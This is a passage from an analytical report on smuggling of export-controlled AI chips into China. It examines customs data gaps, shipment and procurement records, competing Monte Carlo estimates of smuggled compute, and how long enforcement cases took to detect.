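Malaysian customs has caught such false declarations. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that on October 15, 2026, officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million, declared as electric components. The servers were in transit between two Asian countries that officials would not name. In June, officers at the same airport had seized 72 servers that were also falsely described. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* puts the value of all seizures linked to the suspected network at over $25 million. That is less than 1 percent of Epoch AI's gap, although the seizures came after the period Epoch AI studied.

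### Innocent reasons for a gap

Two countries' trade figures rarely agree, even when nobody is smuggling anything. At least five ordinary causes could contribute to the $3.2 billion.

Country of origin causes the most trouble. Most countries record imports by where the goods were made, but exports by where they are supposed to go. If a server is assembled in Malaysia and sold through a dealer in Singapore, China may therefore record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. China's imports from Malaysia then exceed Malaysia's recorded exports to China, as they would with smuggling. The same practice can also hide smuggling. A server built in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia should count in China as Taiwanese, and would enter the $3.8 billion only if the importer named Malaysia as its origin. An analyst can partly check for indirect sales by adding up Malaysia's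 server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong. If these are small, indirect sales can't explain much of the gap.

Re-exports cause a similar problem. Goods may pass through a free-trade zone without formally entering the country, and some statistical offices don't count them as exports. If Malaysia left such goods out of its export figures and China counted them as imports, lawful trade in ordinary servers would appear as Chinese imports with no matching Malaysian exports.

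The effect of valuation differences is easier to bound. Export values usually exclude international freight and insurance, while import values usually include them. If these costs added 10 percent, the $0.6 billion in exports that Malaysia recorded would appear as $0.66 billion in China's import data. Even if the importers declared a price 50 percent higher, about the markup that Gate of the Era charged, the figure would be $0.9 billion, leaving $2.9 billion unexplained.

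Timing matters even less. A server that leaves in December and arrives in January is recorded as an export in one year and an import in the next, but over a two-year period this affects only the first and last few weeks. China's imports averaged about $160 million a month, so a one-month delay would probably shift a few hundred million dollars at most.

The two customs offices may put the same machine under different product codes, for example if one treats a server without its memory as a part and the other treats it as a computer. The "server" category also contains ordinary machines without AI chips. Unit prices would help tell them apart, because AI servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each and most ordinary ones cost far less.

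Of these five causes, valuation and timing are clearly too small to explain the gap. Origin rules, re-exports and product codes could each be large. Epoch AI describes the data as "consistent with" more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. That wording is suitably cautious, but the amount is nearly the whole gap, so the innocent causes would explain almost none of it. A range that started well below $3 billion would be easier to defend.

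The history of a gap between two countries' trade records can help explain it. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares American records of imports from China with Chinese records of exports to the United States, and measures each year's gap against the average before the 2018 trade war. Constant differences in method should produce a fairly steady gap, so a sudden change needs another explanation. For Malaysia, a gap that opened only after the export controls began would be much more suspicious than one that had existed since 2015. But several things can change at once. The Council on Foreign Relations, discussing a break in China's trade figures around 2020, lists tariffs, pandemic shipping problems and relocated factories among the possible causes, and warns that mirror data alone cannot separate them.

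Nvidia may have accidentally created a better test of whether China's server imports from Malaysia contain many Nvidia chips. In November 2026, according to CNA, it told server makers to stop shipping to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while they worked out how to comply with the new American rule. The halt should affect servers with Nvidia chips but not most ordinary servers. If China's recorded server imports from Malaysia fall sharply in the following months, the earlier imports probably contained a lot of Nvidia hardware. If the imports don't fall, the result will be harder to interpret, because smugglers could still be using servers that were already in Malaysia.

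### A flow without serial numbers

If smuggling explains most of the gap, nearly all of it has escaped prosecution. Among the American cases with known routes, Earthmade's is the largest that involves Malaysia, at a little over $300 million, and some of its servers went through Singapore. The gap is about ten times as large. No other kind of evidence can reveal smuggling on that scale without a tip, a seized phone or a dealer willing to talk.

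The Information reported in late 2026 that a network of companies had helped move around 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China, and it linked Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary to the network. Outlook India notes that Reuters could not verify the report. The $3.2 billion customs gap gives the allegation some support but doesn't confirm it, because the gap is less than half the alleged amount and isn't linked to named companies.

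Servers in the Shanghai Kezhan shipment were priced at $264,108 each. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy about 12,100 servers, or 97,000 chips. Adding this number to the known cases could count some chips twice. For instance, if Megaspeed's missing chips went from Malaysia to China, the $3.2 billion gap may already include them.

The gap also doesn't help anyone find a chip, because a trade statistic consists of a product code, a value, a period and two countries. The Rakyat Post reports that Gigabyte traced the Shanghai rack to a particular customer by its serial number, but nobody can work backward from a monthly total to a serial number. A gap would justify inspecting data centers in Malaysia, but it would not show which entries in a register to correct.

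The amount smuggled can also be larger than the gap. If a smuggler declares servers as electrical parts in both countries, they will be missing from both sets of server statistics and the totals will match. Chips carried in a suitcase will not appear in either country's statistics.

### Shipment by shipment

Some countries' trade data are available for individual shipments, with company names and a description of the goods. In a study published in September 2026, the research group C4ADS used such data from Southeast Asia to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs, worth about $13.4 million in total. The shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

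The average shipment was worth $268,000, about the price of one server. But one buyer, the Hong Kong company Profit New Limited, traded $8.7 million worth of chips on a single day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's account of the full study. If the $13.4 million includes that day's trade, the trade accounts for about two-thirds of the total.

Some of the chips went from Taiwan to Vietnam and then to Hong Kong. Vietnam has facilities that test chips, which is a plausible reason to send them there. But several valuable shipments had no recorded weight, freight or insurance cost, and some had suspiciously round values. The blank fields make the declared values less reliable, but they don't prove smuggling. Claims about the Indian route also call for some caution, because the Indian government has not confirmed any comparable smuggling case, according to Outlook India.

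Another investigative group, All Eyes on Wagner (2025), had earlier used export data to find six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060. One route went through a Vietnamese company in July and October 2024. Since C4ADS covered the same country and years, the two groups may have found some of the same shipments.

C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly, so it would have missed a shipment labeled "storage chassis". Anyone who wrote "H100" on a customs form was either careless or not worried about being caught. The $13.4 million is therefore a minimum, and probably a very low one. It is less than half a percent of Epoch AI's gap, but each dollar of it is better supported, because the records include names and dates that an investigator can check.

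### What Chinese institutions bought

Public bodies in China publish tenders and contracts, which sometimes name the hardware. For its 2026 fact sheet *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, C4ADS searched contracts from July 1, 2025, to January 15, 2026.

It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American-designed chips, worth 11.9 million yuan (about $1.7 million). The chips were often buried in large orders covering many products and suppliers. The sellers were often regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products.

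C4ADS describes four purchases as examples, some of which are stronger evidence than others. In the clearest, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute, bought four A100s from a company that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. Peking University's health science center bought Nvidia networking equipment, which is also controlled, but the listed items include no Nvidia GPU. Minzu University bought a facial recognition server, but its make is not stated. The fourth example is a Shanghai Maritime University tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards, which had not yet led to a contract.

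Like the shipment count, the count of 56 chips is a minimum because C4ADS included only chips that the documents named. The search also covered only six and a half months, and private companies don't have to publish their contracts. *Beyond the List* (2026), by WireScreen, a firm that compiles data on Chinese companies, analyzed 54 procurement records from seven months at Tsinghua University alone. The number of records isn't the number of chips, and some tenders fail, but that many records from one university suggest that 56 chips is far too low for the whole country. In a separate search concerned with the Chinese military, WireScreen found the A100 in 177 records, more than any other model.

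Procurement records can establish a minimum number of chips purchased, but not a minimum number smuggled. In 2024, Reuters reviewed hundreds of tender documents and found ten Chinese buyers that had obtained advanced Nvidia chips in servers after the United States widened its controls. Reuters could not determine whether the 11 sellers had used stock from before the restrictions, according to Investor.bg's *Китай се е сдобил с наскоро ограничените за внос в страната чипове*, a Bulgarian account of the story. Nvidia said the products had been widely available before the rules changed. A contract gives the date of the sale inside China but not the date of import, so four A100s bought in 2025 could have entered the country legally in 2021.

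## Estimates of the total

Indictments, customs records and contracts each document some of the smuggled chips, but they don't show how many are missing. To estimate the total, researchers have to assume something about the chips that don't appear in any public record.

In the most detailed attempt, from April 2026, Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate covers only chips that physically entered China, not computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

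Epoch AI estimates this figure in two ways. One starts with chips known to have left the legitimate supply chain, which it calls the diversion side, and the other starts with the dealers who sell such chips in China, the resale side. A smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

Both are Monte Carlo simulations. A computer picks a random value for each uncertain input, from a range the researchers have chosen, and calculates a total. It repeats this many times, and the spread of the totals becomes the interval. The simulation doesn't test whether the chosen ranges are right.

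### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI lists 12 cases of diverted or missing chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100e. It assumes that investigators and journalists have found about 25 percent of all diversion. Simple division gives

282,000 ÷ 0.25 = 1,128,000 H100e,

more than twice the median of 530,000 that Epoch AI reports for the diversion side. The simple calculation overshoots because it treats every listed chip as one that reached China. Epoch AI first discounts the list.

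The largest discounts apply to individual cases. For Super Micro, Epoch AI counts between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers, or 70,500 to 141,000 H100e. For Megaspeed, it counts anything from none of the 50,000 missing chips to all of them, or up to 111,000 H100e. It then applies a general discount for false or exaggerated reports, assuming that reporting is about 80 percent accurate (with a range of 61 to 94 percent). Taking the midpoint for the two big cases and accepting the other ten in full gives

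106,000 + 55,500 + 30,000 ≈ 191,000
191,000 × 0.8 ≈ 153,000
153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 612,000 H100e.

This figure is much closer to 530,000. The remaining difference may come from discounting some cases by more than the midpoints used here, or from a typical detection rate slightly above 25 percent.

The calculation depends heavily on Super Micro and Megaspeed, which account for 252,000 of the 282,000 H100e on the list, or 89 percent. Because the calculation ends with a division, each 10,000 H100e that Epoch AI accepts or rejects in these cases changes the total by about 32,000.

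The evidence on both companies has changed since April. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Nvidia visited more Megaspeed warehouses and now says it has identified "substantially" all of the chips. Nvidia hasn't said how many it found in the warehouses. It also told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers, so its audit is hard to accept without more detail. If all of Megaspeed's chips were accounted for, the estimate from the hand calculation would fall from 612,000 to about 435,000 H100e.

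The Super Micro entry looks somewhat stronger. According to Grunewald, $2.5 billion worth of servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts. This makes it unlikely that Company-1 was running all the servers there, and prosecutors also allege that it wasn't, but the capacity figures don't show where the servers went.

### The assumed detection rate

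The 25 percent detection rate is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI bases it partly on estimates that authorities detect about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud. It argues that smuggled chips should be detected at a higher rate than some other illicit goods, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. Hao Global's guilty plea, for example, covered about seven months of exports and attempted exports.

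That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish a number. A tax office can audit a random sample of returns to see how much evasion its ordinary checks miss, but nobody has inspected a random sample of AI chips. Tax offices also have access to taxpayers, while American investigators have little access to the many chip buyers and dealers in China. The true rate could easily be half or twice the rate for tax evasion.

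The choice matters more than any other in the model. Starting from the same 153,000 H100e of discounted cases, the total would be

- 1.5 million if investigators have found 10 percent,
- 612,000 if they have found 25 percent,
- 255,000 if they have found 60 percent,
- 191,000 if they have found 80 percent.

Epoch AI is inconsistent about the range it used. Its main text gives a 90 percent interval of 10 to 80 percent for the detection rate, with a median of 25 percent, while a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent, with a median of 24.5 percent. If the rate follows a lognormal distribution, the kind Epoch AI uses for the number of sellers, the median is the square root of the two ends multiplied together:

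√(0.10 × 0.60) ≈ 24.5 percent
√(0.10 × 0.80) ≈ 28.3 percent.

Only the footnote's numbers therefore fit each other exactly, but the published results fit the main text's range better. With the main text's upper end of 80 percent, a rough calculation from Epoch AI's other assumptions gives a median of about 540,000 H100e and an interval of about 180,000 to 1.6 million, almost the same as Epoch AI's result for the diversion side. With the footnote's 60 percent, the median is about 620,000 and the interval starts near 230,000. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the rate, but it affects how likely a low total is.

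Using a fixed detection rate also raises the estimate whenever investigators find more chips, even if the true total hasn't changed. Suppose smugglers have moved 600,000 H100e, and investigators have found 150,000, or 25 percent. If investigators then find another 30,000, the detection rate rises to 30 percent, but a researcher who still divides by 25 percent will raise the estimate to 720,000. The October 2026 charges against the owner of Earthmade would raise the estimate in this way even if the original calculation had already allowed for the chips involved.

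The rate probably differs between large and small schemes too. A company that becomes one of a server maker's largest customers is more likely to be audited than a student with six chips in his luggage. Epoch AI's median implies that about 380,000 smuggled H100e have escaped public notice. That equals nearly three more schemes the size of the entire Super Micro allegation, or about 80 the size of the biggest single order on Epoch AI's list, a broker's 4,800 chips. Eighty medium schemes seem more plausible than three more giant ones, which would be hard to hide, but large schemes can stay out of the news for a long time. If The Information's report of a network that moved about 240,000 chips is right, one group could account for a large part of the missing total.

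### From sellers to a total

The resale-side estimate follows a method that CNAS used in 2025 to estimate smuggling in 2024. It multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells.

For the number of sellers, CNAS started with the roughly 70 that The Wall Street Journal had found and assumed that the true number could be half or double that, which gave a range of 38 to 150. For volume, CNAS assumed between 17 and 1,000 chips a month per seller, or 204 to 12,000 a year. The middle of each range, on a logarithmic scale, gives

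√(38 × 150) ≈ 75 sellers
√(204 × 12,000) ≈ 1,560 chips a year
75 × 1,560 ≈ 117,000 chips a year.

The range for sales per seller is the doubtful part of the estimate. The bottom of CNAS's range is about 200 chips per seller per year, the average it inferred from news reports. At that rate, 75 sellers would move only 15,000 chips a year. CNAS had good reason to go higher, because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and a few dealers of that size can outsell all the small ones. Most of the 117,000-chip estimate therefore depends on a judgment about how common large deals are.

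CNAS also modeled a second route, in which smugglers set up real cloud companies and send part of their hardware to China. It assumed one to ten such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40 to 99 percent of them. It gave only a 20 percent chance that smugglers were using this route alongside the small dealers in 2024. With both routes included, the median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips. CNAS said its method probably understated how difficult smuggling is, because it focused on ways a scheme could succeed. However, Company-1's alleged purchases of about 80,000 chips over two years suggest that large front companies deserved more weight, at least by 2025.

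Epoch AI kept most of these ranges and extended them to 2025. Fewer reporters counted sellers that year, so it widened the range for the number of sellers to between 20 and 200. For April to July 2025, when the H20 restrictions drove buyers to the gray market, it also allowed for much larger dealers, each selling at a rate of up to 40,000 chips a year. That limit is consistent with the sales of Gate of the Era, which came to nearly $400 million in three months. At the average price in the Financial Times account, that would be about 9,600 chips, or a rate of 38,000 a year.

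Epoch AI's simulation combines an average volume shared by all sellers with separate draws for each one, so that sellers share good and bad years but still differ from one another. With only the shared average, a single high or low draw would move the whole market and the range would be too wide. Separate draws alone would make the range too narrow, because the highs and lows would largely cancel.

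Finally, it scales the result up for chips that never pass through dealers. It assumes that dealers and brokers handle 82 percent of smuggled chips, with a range of 57 to 96 percent, partly because every known diversion case involved middlemen. That reasoning is shaky because middlemen have to advertise, negotiate and find customers, which makes cases that involve them easier to discover. A Chinese company that smuggled chips for itself could stay hidden much longer. If middlemen handled only half of the trade, the resale estimate would be about 64 percent higher.

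The resale side gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Combining the two sides

Epoch AI combines the two results by averaging them in each run of the simulation. It gives more weight to the diversion side, which rests on more cases with specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000, even though a weighted average of the two medians (530,000 for diversion and 700,000 for the other side) would be below their midpoint of 615,000.

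This happens because both sides include a small chance of a very high total. Suppose each side could only give 300,000, 500,000 or 1.3 million, all equally likely. Each has a median of 500,000. Pairing them produces nine equally likely averages, which in thousands are

300, 400, 400, 500, **800**, 800, 900, 900, 1,300.

The middle one is 800,000, well above either side's median, even though neither side's evidence has changed. Epoch AI notes this effect itself.

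Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high draw on one side is often averaged with an ordinary one on the other. The narrower interval is justified only if the two sides are wrong for different reasons, but five cases appear on both sides, and both draw on the same newspaper investigations from 2024. If those reporters had been misled about the size of the market, both estimates would be too high. A more cautious method would use one side or the other at random in each run, which would give an interval of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million.

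"Very likely" would be a fairer description than "almost certain" for Epoch AI's claim that smugglers moved more than 300,000 H100e. The narrower interval also makes this claim look stronger than it is, but even that interval starts at 290,000, which leaves slightly more than a 5 percent chance that the total is below 300,000. On the diversion side alone, the chance is about one in five. The known cases add up to almost 300,000 H100e, but they don't guarantee a minimum either, because Epoch AI discounts them before using them.

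### Estimates with shared inputs

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e, with a range of 193,500 to 1.345 million. This includes about 140,000 for 2024 and 312,000 for 2025. The table below uses Epoch AI's comparison of the three estimates, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

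| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | Uses the CNAS figure | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| 2025, chips | None | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | About 140,000 | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025, H100e | None | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
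| Both years, H100e | None | 452,000 (193,500 to 1.345 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and ran a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI took its ranges for the number of sellers and their volumes from CNAS. If CNAS was wrong about how many chips a typical dealer sells, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. The main new evidence is Epoch AI's analysis of diversion, though some of its cases come from the same news reports.

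The estimates differ partly because they convert chips into computing power differently. CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips smuggled in 2024 were older models such as the A100, which are much slower than an H100. ChinaTalk treated all 140,000 chips as equal to H100s, which probably overstates their computing power. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half of the smuggled chips were Blackwell chips, a higher share than ChinaTalk assumes.

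ChinaTalk's range is also wider than it needs to be. It equals the range one gets by adding the two years' low ends together and their high ends together. The true total would be near either end only if both years' figures were near that same end of their ranges, which is unlikely unless the errors in the two estimates have the same cause.

When the Super Micro indictment became public, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 H100e to 312,000. ChinaTalk admits that every new data point can "wildly alter the estimate".

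The newsletter also estimated China's total computing power from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models. Both methods gave about 2.8 million H100e, which is some support for the total but not for the smuggling estimate. More than a million of those H100e are rented abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, so smuggling could be 300,000 higher or lower and a change in rentals could offset it, leaving the total the same.

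Smuggled chips make up a large part of China's computing power by any of these estimates. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled or offshore chips, according to an Epoch AI figure quoted in *Weekly*, an issue of the newsletter Chip Briefing. Smuggled chips would be 36 percent of the computing power in China if Epoch AI's median estimate is added to that figure, and 58 percent if its upper limit is added. ChinaTalk's figures give about 25 percent.

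Earlier forecasts are a reason to distrust narrow ranges. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) estimated that smugglers could move 5,500 chips in 2025 if they aimed for large quantities, with a 95 percent interval of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is 280,000, about 50 times as high and above the top of the interval. Epoch AI's figure is also an estimate, so the gap doesn't prove that the forecast failed. But the Super Micro case alone allegedly involved at least 40,000 chips, about seven times the forecast for the whole trade.

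### Higher and lower claims since April

Later claims about the total range from almost nothing to several times Epoch AI's median. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. SemiAnalysis also says the US Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion, but it hasn't disclosed the number of chips or their models.

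Tom's Hardware divided the 1.5 gigawatts by each chip's rated power, which gives 1.5 million B200s at 1,000 watts each or about 2.1 million H200s at 700 watts each. But servers also use power for processors, memory and fans, and data centers need more for cooling. If SemiAnalysis included these uses in its power figure, it would supply fewer chips. Grunewald gives 100 megawatts for Company-1's roughly 80,000 chips, or 1,250 watts per chip. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would supply about 1.2 million chips, or about 2.1 million H100e with the same mix of models.

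This is still above Epoch AI's upper limit of 1.6 million, but the two estimates cover different periods. Epoch AI's ends at the close of 2025, and SemiAnalysis published its figure almost a year later. Until SemiAnalysis explains its method, its figure suggests that Epoch AI's estimate may be too low, but it isn't a better estimate.

In *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, Fernholz credits Epoch AI with estimating that about two million chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's April model gives an estimate of 466,000, with an upper limit of about 1.1 million. The two million figure may come from a later revision or a mistake.

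At the other extreme, an Nvidia spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* described diversion as "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". This could be accurate for the court cases alone. If half of the servers that Company-1 bought went to China, they would account for about 0.35 percent of the world's roughly 20 million H100e. But using the court cases as an estimate of the total assumes that all diversion is detected, which is much less plausible than any detection rate in Epoch AI's range.

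### Why nobody can compare two lists

Statisticians have a way to estimate a hidden total without borrowing a detection rate from tax evasion. It is called capture-recapture, and biologists use it to count animals. Suppose a biologist catches 100 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches another 100 and finds that 20 have marks. The marked fish appear to be a fifth of the population, so the lake holds about 500. In general,

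total = (size of first catch × size of second catch) ÷ number in both.

The first catch could be a list of chips that investigators know left the supply chain, and the second a list of chips found in China. The share of chips on the second list that also appear on the first would be a direct estimate of the detection rate.

Super Micro's alleged diversions and the Financial Times' reporting from China might seem to provide two such lists. They cover about 80,000 and 24,000 chips. If 12,000 chips were in both, the total would be

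80,000 × 24,000 ÷ 12,000 = 160,000 chips.

If only 2,400 were in both the newspaper's total and the alleged diversions, the estimate would be 800,000. The overlap is unknown because neither count comes with public serial numbers that would let an outsider check whether the same machine appears in both.

The five cases that Epoch AI enters on both sides of its model can't replace this comparison, because Epoch AI entered the same news reports in both tables and nobody found the same chip twice. Putting the computing power from the two tables into the formula therefore gives a meaningless total of about 1.6 million H100e.

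Even with serial numbers, the estimated total could be too low. The formula assumes that chips on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the second. But reporters probably find the largest dealers most easily, and those dealers may buy from the largest smugglers, whom investigators also find most easily. The lists would then overlap too much, which would lower the estimate. Still, even a small sample of chips in China, chosen with some care and with serial numbers recorded, would be better evidence than an analogy with tax evasion.

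There may be ways to collect one. Tom's Hardware reports that the Israeli security firm Lava recently identified 32 B300s in the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company. Lava found them through Nvidia's monitoring software, which data center operators sometimes leave open to outsiders without a password. It could not tell where the chips physically were. But if a search like this also returned an identifier for each chip, Nvidia could look up who had bought it and whether investigators already knew of the buyer.

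### The share of the world's chips

Epoch AI's median is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power. With a world total of 20 million H100e, tracking completeness would be

1 − 660,000 ÷ 20,000,000 ≈ 97 percent.

At the low end of Epoch AI's interval, it would be 98.5 percent, and at the high end, 92 percent.

The world total is also an estimate. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected its data on chip owners because it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from another category. The error had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5 percent. The correction hardly changes the result here, since 660,000 is 3.1 percent of 21 million. But it was larger than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling to China, so nobody could find the smuggled chips by subtracting known holdings from world production.

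The 97 percent figure is the highest share of chips a register could record correctly if smuggling to China were its only source of error. The calculation counts every chip that smugglers did not take to China as correctly recorded, but no register actually does this for the other 97 percent, and nobody designed the existing system to track chips. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, argued in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that the US government should at least know about purchases of hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips anywhere in the world. That was still a proposal in November 2026.

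Other errors would lower completeness further. Smugglers also supply other countries. CNAS cites a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Owners also lawfully resell, move and scrap chips without telling anyone. If such lawful changes left the records for 2 percent of the world's computing power out of date, another 400,000 H100e would be recorded incorrectly, and completeness would fall to about 95 percent.

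The world average also hides a large difference between owners. By King's figures, large American cloud companies hold about 80 percent of advanced AI computing power, and none of the known smuggling cases involves chips from their data centers. The remaining 20 percent is about 4 million H100e. If all the smuggled chips came from that part of the market, then

1 − 660,000 ÷ 4,000,000 ≈ 84 percent.

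Across Epoch AI's interval, this figure would range from 60 to 93 percent. An inspector looking for hidden chips would search mainly in this smaller part of the market, where, at the median estimate, about one H100e in six would be missing from its recorded location.

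## How long detection took

An estimate of missing chips applies to a single date. Some chips that nobody knew were missing at the end of 2025 have since appeared in indictments, and others probably will. The number unaccounted for on any date therefore depends on how many schemes investigators discover and how quickly they discover them.

Court papers usually give the start of a scheme and the date of the charges, but often leave out when officials first became suspicious. The table lists the main cases by starting date. The last column shows the number of months from the first alleged act to the public charge, listing or news report.

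| Case | First alleged act | First known official action | Last known shipment | Charge, listing or report | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | Not public | July 2025 | August 2025 | 34 |
| Earthmade | 2023 | Not public | 2024 or later | October 2026 | 33 to 45 |
| Thailand orders | May 2023 | Not public | Nothing shipped | March 2026 | 34 |
| Janford Realtor | September 2023 | Not public | January 2025; officials stopped two more | November 2025 | 26 |
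| Super Micro | First half of 2024 | December 2025 | 2025 | March 2026 | 21 to 27 |
| Singapore fraud case | May 2024 | By February 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 | 9 |
| Megaspeed (diversion unproven) | June 2024, first imports | 2024 | November 2025 | Press, October 2025; Entity List, November 2026 | 16 and 29 |
| Gatekeeper | October 2024 | February 2025 | May 2025 | December 2025 | 14 |
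| Taiwan case | 2025 at the earliest | Not public | Not public | 2026 | Under 24 |
| Shanghai rack | Late 2025 | None known | Late 2025 | Press, November 2026 | About 12 |

Several of these dates are rough. For Earthmade, NDTV Profit reports shipments in 2023 and 2024, but it also says the conspiracy lasted "until at least mid-August" without giving the year. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a paper on locating chips by radio, adds that the indictment lists RTX 5090 graphics cards. Nvidia released that card in January 2025, so part of the scheme probably continued after 2024.

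The Super Micro range starts with Company-1's orders. These began by June 2024, because Company-1 was already a large customer in the fiscal year that ended that month, but prosecutors have not said when the first server went on to China. Nonpro Archive notes that a grand jury's indictment was filed under seal on March 17, 2026, and that the court unsealed it two days later. The Singapore dates assume that the 917 servers bought from Aperia are part of the fraud case. For Taiwan, the only limit on the start date is that Nvidia did not begin shipping the B300 until 2025.

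No chips were exported under the Thailand orders, so the 34 months are not a detection lag. The server maker questioned the first order in January 2024, about three months after English placed it. Prosecutors filed their complaints on March 20, 2026, according to the Justice Department, so 26 of the 34 months passed after the server maker had raised questions.

The last column also overstates how long a typical chip went unnoticed, because it counts from the first act in each case. In the ALX case, the Justice Department alleges exports from October 2022, the month the controls began, to July 2025. If the company shipped at a steady rate, the average chip left about 17 months before the charges, half the figure in the table. In the Janford Realtor case, the first of the 400 A100s left 13 months before the charges, although the alleged conspiracy was twice as old.

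### Gatekeeper, month by month

Gatekeeper has the most detailed public chronology, which The Wire China, a magazine on Chinese business, assembled from court documents. In October 2024 Haochun Hsu's company bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each connect up to eight GPUs, from Lenovo for $10.8 million. The order came to about 480 chips. In November a courier collected the baseboards in North Carolina and flew them from New York to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

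In January 2025 Hsu ordered another 300 baseboards, with 2,400 chips, for $55.6 million. BIS agents detained the first 32 of them when he tried to export them through Atlanta in February. That was about four months after the first purchase and three months after the first chips left the country.

Hsu continued the scheme by switching to the warehouses near New York where workers relabeled the chips. Investigators later found five deliveries to those warehouses. The group allegedly declared the chips as "adapters" and exported them to Canada, probably on their way to China. Agents did not receive information about pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse until early May. An undercover agent went there two days later, and BIS soon removed the chips.

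The smugglers apparently thought thieves had taken the chips. On May 20 one of their associates offered the undercover agent a $1 million ransom, and a week later a team came to check the goods while investigators watched on surveillance cameras. When the smugglers returned with three trucks to collect the chips, BIS formally detained the shipment. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October, and the Justice Department announced the case on December 8, 2025.

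The first official action came four months into the case, the known shipments ended after seven months, and the announcement came after 14. An outsider who knew only the announcement date would have estimated a lag more than three times as long as the four months to official action. But four months understates how long detection took, because agents do not seem to have learned about the warehouses from the Atlanta shipment. Discovery of the chips that went through New Jersey depended on the May tip.

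### Megaspeed: two years from inquiry to listing

Much more time passed between discovery and public action in the Megaspeed case. Under pressure from Congress, the Commerce and Justice departments published a joint chronology on November 17, 2026, and MeriTalk, a government technology news site, summarized it. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed. In June, BIS agents and Singapore police inspected the company's premises, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

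The public learned of the inquiry from The New York Times in October 2025. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List on November 23, 2026, at least 22 months after the inquiry opened and 17 months after the site visit. Neither department has announced charges.

Megaspeed imported thousands of GB300s five months after Nvidia's sales ended. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on a conservative site, reports that Chris McGuire, the former White House official, asked whether Nvidia's ban covered two affiliates, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International. The joint statement did not include an answer. BIS named both affiliates when it finally listed Megaspeed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Unlike Nvidia's ban, which covered only its own sales, a government listing binds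 every seller.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized the delay, saying that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had favored a listing for months but Commerce had not, according to Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action*. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that his department had ignored repeated warnings.

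Cantwell also accused the Commerce Department of suspending its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted it, and of thereby letting Megaspeed keep acquiring chips, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026). She relied on press reports, which disagree about who was responsible for the suspension. RedState, citing The New York Times, reports that the Justice Department asked the Commerce agents to pause. Commerce says its agents followed procedure.

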